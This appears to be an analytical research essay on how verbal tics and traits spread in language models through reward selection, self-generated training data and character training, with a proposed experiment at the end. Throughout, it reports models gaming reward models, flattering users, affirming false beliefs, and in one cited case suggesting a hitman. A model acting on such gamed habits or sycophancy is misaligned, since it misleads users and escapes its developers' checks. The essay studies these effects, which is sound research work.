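The figure of 76.2% is unlikely to be due to chance. No fraction with a denominator below 21 rounds to 76.2%, so OpenAI must have compared at least 21 datasets. If the reward had an independent, even chance of favouring creature words in each dataset, it would favour them in 16 or more out of 21 only 1.3% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because OpenAI chose this reward after seeing that it stood out from others.

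The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Playful answers should score well on a reward for playfulness, and they may also mention goblins more often. Selection can spread an expression in either case. Researchers could check whether the word itself raised the scores by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in high-scoring answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such test.

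The word's frequency rose by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, as one would expect if training raised its log-odds by the same amount everywhere. Adding a constant *c* to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its probability by about e^*c*, whatever the prompt. The absolute changes can still differ greatly. If 4% of Nerdy replies mentioned goblins (an invented figure), then with a 78-fold gap the rate elsewhere would be about 0.05%. Doubling both rates would add four percentage points under the Nerdy prompt and about 0.05 points elsewhere.

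The last step has the weakest support. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. Fine-tuning on recycled answers could explain this. But GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI knew about the reward, so the reward may have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reward or only the recycled answers, so the share of the increase that came from recycled answers is unknown.

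Recycling a model's text as training data also does not always make a tic more common. If an older model wrote the text and the new model starts without the tic, fine-tuning can pass it on without making it more frequent than it was in the older model. For the tic to become more frequent, it must appear more often in the training text than in the older model's ordinary answers. That could happen if developers kept the answers with the highest rewards, or if the older model wrote them under the Nerdy prompt and developers then removed the prompt. OpenAI has not published how it chose the answers.

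The goblins are thus an example of selection by a reward. They aren't evidence about low temperature, because OpenAI doesn't report its sampling settings, and low temperature would usually make such a rare word even rarer. Nor can they be used as evidence of self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't describe what produced the Nerdy scores or test whether the scorer gave higher scores to its own wording.

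### A controlled test with goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how such a habit spreads in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers written by another model that was told to always include the word "goblin". Every training example had the same system prompt, and they then counted how often the word appeared under that prompt and others. They repeated this with 15 different training prompts.

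When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others, while Llama mentioned them in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively. When the training prompt was "playful mentor", which sounds more like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

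Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how far each prompt moves the model's internal activity from its default state. Across goblins and three other trained behaviours, a behaviour spread less when it was learned under a prompt that moved this activity farther. The correlation between distance and how little the behaviour spread averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Differences in measurement and training may explain why the playful mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the habit spread from the Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues subtracted one percentage from another, while OpenAI compared proportional growth. By subtraction, a tic at 4% under one prompt and 0.05% elsewhere would count as almost entirely confined to that prompt, even if both rates had just doubled. OpenAI's reward also acted through reinforcement learning, while the small models learned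 from finished examples.

Earlier training may also help a habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under other prompts, the average gap dropped from 63.5 points to 4.8. A habit might therefore spread more easily during personality training if the model already has it by default.

Self-written text can also keep a tic from spreading to other prompts. In another test, the researchers mixed in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while its rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 62.7%. The model wrote the added text before it had the tic, so the text had much the same effect as outside data.

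### Other developers' accounts

Developers have published little since then that would allow a similar analysis. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) describes the two newer OpenAI models as using less jargon and fewer "unusual turns of phrase", but gives no rates. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It describes OpenAI's own material on Sol and Luna as goals and selected demonstrations.

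Anthropic did publish a measurement of one trait, unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. An automated audit rated its models on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over about 4,000 investigations each. The scale doesn't measure repeated wording, so a model could improve on it and still open every reply with the same phrase. Xiaomi's account from September 2026 was about repeated tool calls, not repeated wording. Users have complained about recurrent vocabulary in Grok 4.7 and coined expressions in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but, as Wu and colleagues note, such posts don't show how often these occur.

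*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits that fit the first part of OpenAI's loop. The paper's model guides people through psychological exercises and was trained with a preference reward model. The method added a penalty for elaborate restatement of the person's message at step 117 and one for em dashes "between nearly every clause" at step 152. Penalties for long explanations and unprompted reassurance followed within 15 steps. The list doesn't give the habits' frequencies, but it suggests that a developer who removes one rewarded habit may soon have to deal with others.

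A trait can also become too strong without any distinctive phrase appearing in the model's output. Wu and colleagues report that a 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model overly validating, and that OpenAI's standard evaluations and preference signals did not detect the problem. OpenAI later withdrew the update. Wu and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when users expressed sadness. Neither case involved repeated rounds of training on data the model had written itself.

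### Results from Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues measured how character training changed the traits that a model prefers to show. They offered the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies and a list of about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the odds that trait A beats trait B are

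$$10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

where *R* is a trait's score. A gap of 100 points means that the model chooses the higher trait 64% of the time, and a gap of 200 means 76%.

Before training, most scores were near 1,000. Training with the constitution for the loving persona spread them out much more, so the models had stronger preferences for and against particular traits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would also widen the gaps, since it squares the odds for every pair, which is equivalent to doubling every gap. But character training also changed the order of the traits, which temperature can't do, so the wider spread isn't evidence of mode-seeking sampling.

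The three models also became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait scores rising from 0.44 to 0.87. Before training, Qwen more often chose to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Part of the increase may be statistical, because measurement noise easily reorders close scores.

According to the judge, the self-written stage did not make replies less coherent. The judge preferred the fully trained models to models trained only by distillation in 75% to 88% of comparisons. Maiya and colleagues also claim that trained characters are less exaggerated, and give the example of a user who was fed up with her husband. A GPT-4o model from another study suggested hiring a hitman, while their malevolent Llama model asked leading questions about whether the marriage was worth continuing.

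In the published replies, some stock expressions persist after introspection, the self-written stage, and others disappear. Asked for the population of the United States, the poetic Llama model used images of rivers, autumn leaves, a tapestry and a mosaic after both distillation and introspection. The sycophantic model called the user's perspective on music history "truly remarkable" after both stages, though its second reply contained less praise. The humorous model's haiku was about snow before training and after distillation, but about popcorn after introspection. There is only one reply per stage, so these examples don't show how often any expression appeared.

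Maiya and colleagues claim that the variety of the self-conversations reduced model collapse. As an example of this variety, they mention a conversation in which two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in great detail. But the claim is untested, because the paper gives no figures for variety and doesn't compare models trained on only one kind of text.

### The missing comparison

Open Character Training cannot show whether expressions grow from round to round, because each model wrote its own character data only once. The teacher's answers, the constitution in the prompt and the sampling settings, which never varied, also affected the text. The three models aren't independent trials, because they learned from the same teacher and constitutions. They would probably have converged even if the self-written text had no effect.

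None of the studies cited so far runs repeated rounds of training on self-written character data while varying the temperature, the number of drafts or the judge. The experiments with many rounds used models without an intended character, and OpenAI's case covers several models that differ in other ways too.

Some developers of character data use a judge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model checked whether each synthetic document clearly showed one particular claim about an assistant and whether the portrayal was consistent with the whole constitution. Its instructions were not to reward "merely repeating words". A pass-or-fail filter can be much weaker than best-of-*n* selection. If 80% of documents pass, no expression can become more than 1.25 times as common in one round. But because this judge reviewed documents one at a time, it would still miss a phrase that recurs across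 the corpus of 13,582 documents.

The missing experiment could start from one model after distillation and repeat the introspection stage for five rounds. In the baseline, the model would write at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and the researchers would train it on every transcript. Other versions would lower the temperature to 0.7 or keep the best of four drafts. In the versions with selection, the judge would be the latest model, the original one or an unrelated one. All versions would use the same prompts and the same number of training transcripts.

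Including the constitution in the prompt every round can also make a caring phrase more common. The baseline would measure that growth, so the researchers could attribute only the difference from the baseline to sampling or judging. A second baseline without the constitution would show how much of the growth comes from the prompt.

After each round, the researchers would sample replies to new, ordinary prompts at a temperature of 1, without the constitution. They would count phrases from a list written in advance and separately rate the intensity of the trait. The list should include both common and rare phrases, because low temperature and selection can have opposite effects on rare ones. A thousand replies per round would be enough to detect a phrase's rise from 5% of replies to 8%, but detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1%, as in the goblin example, would take about 44,000.
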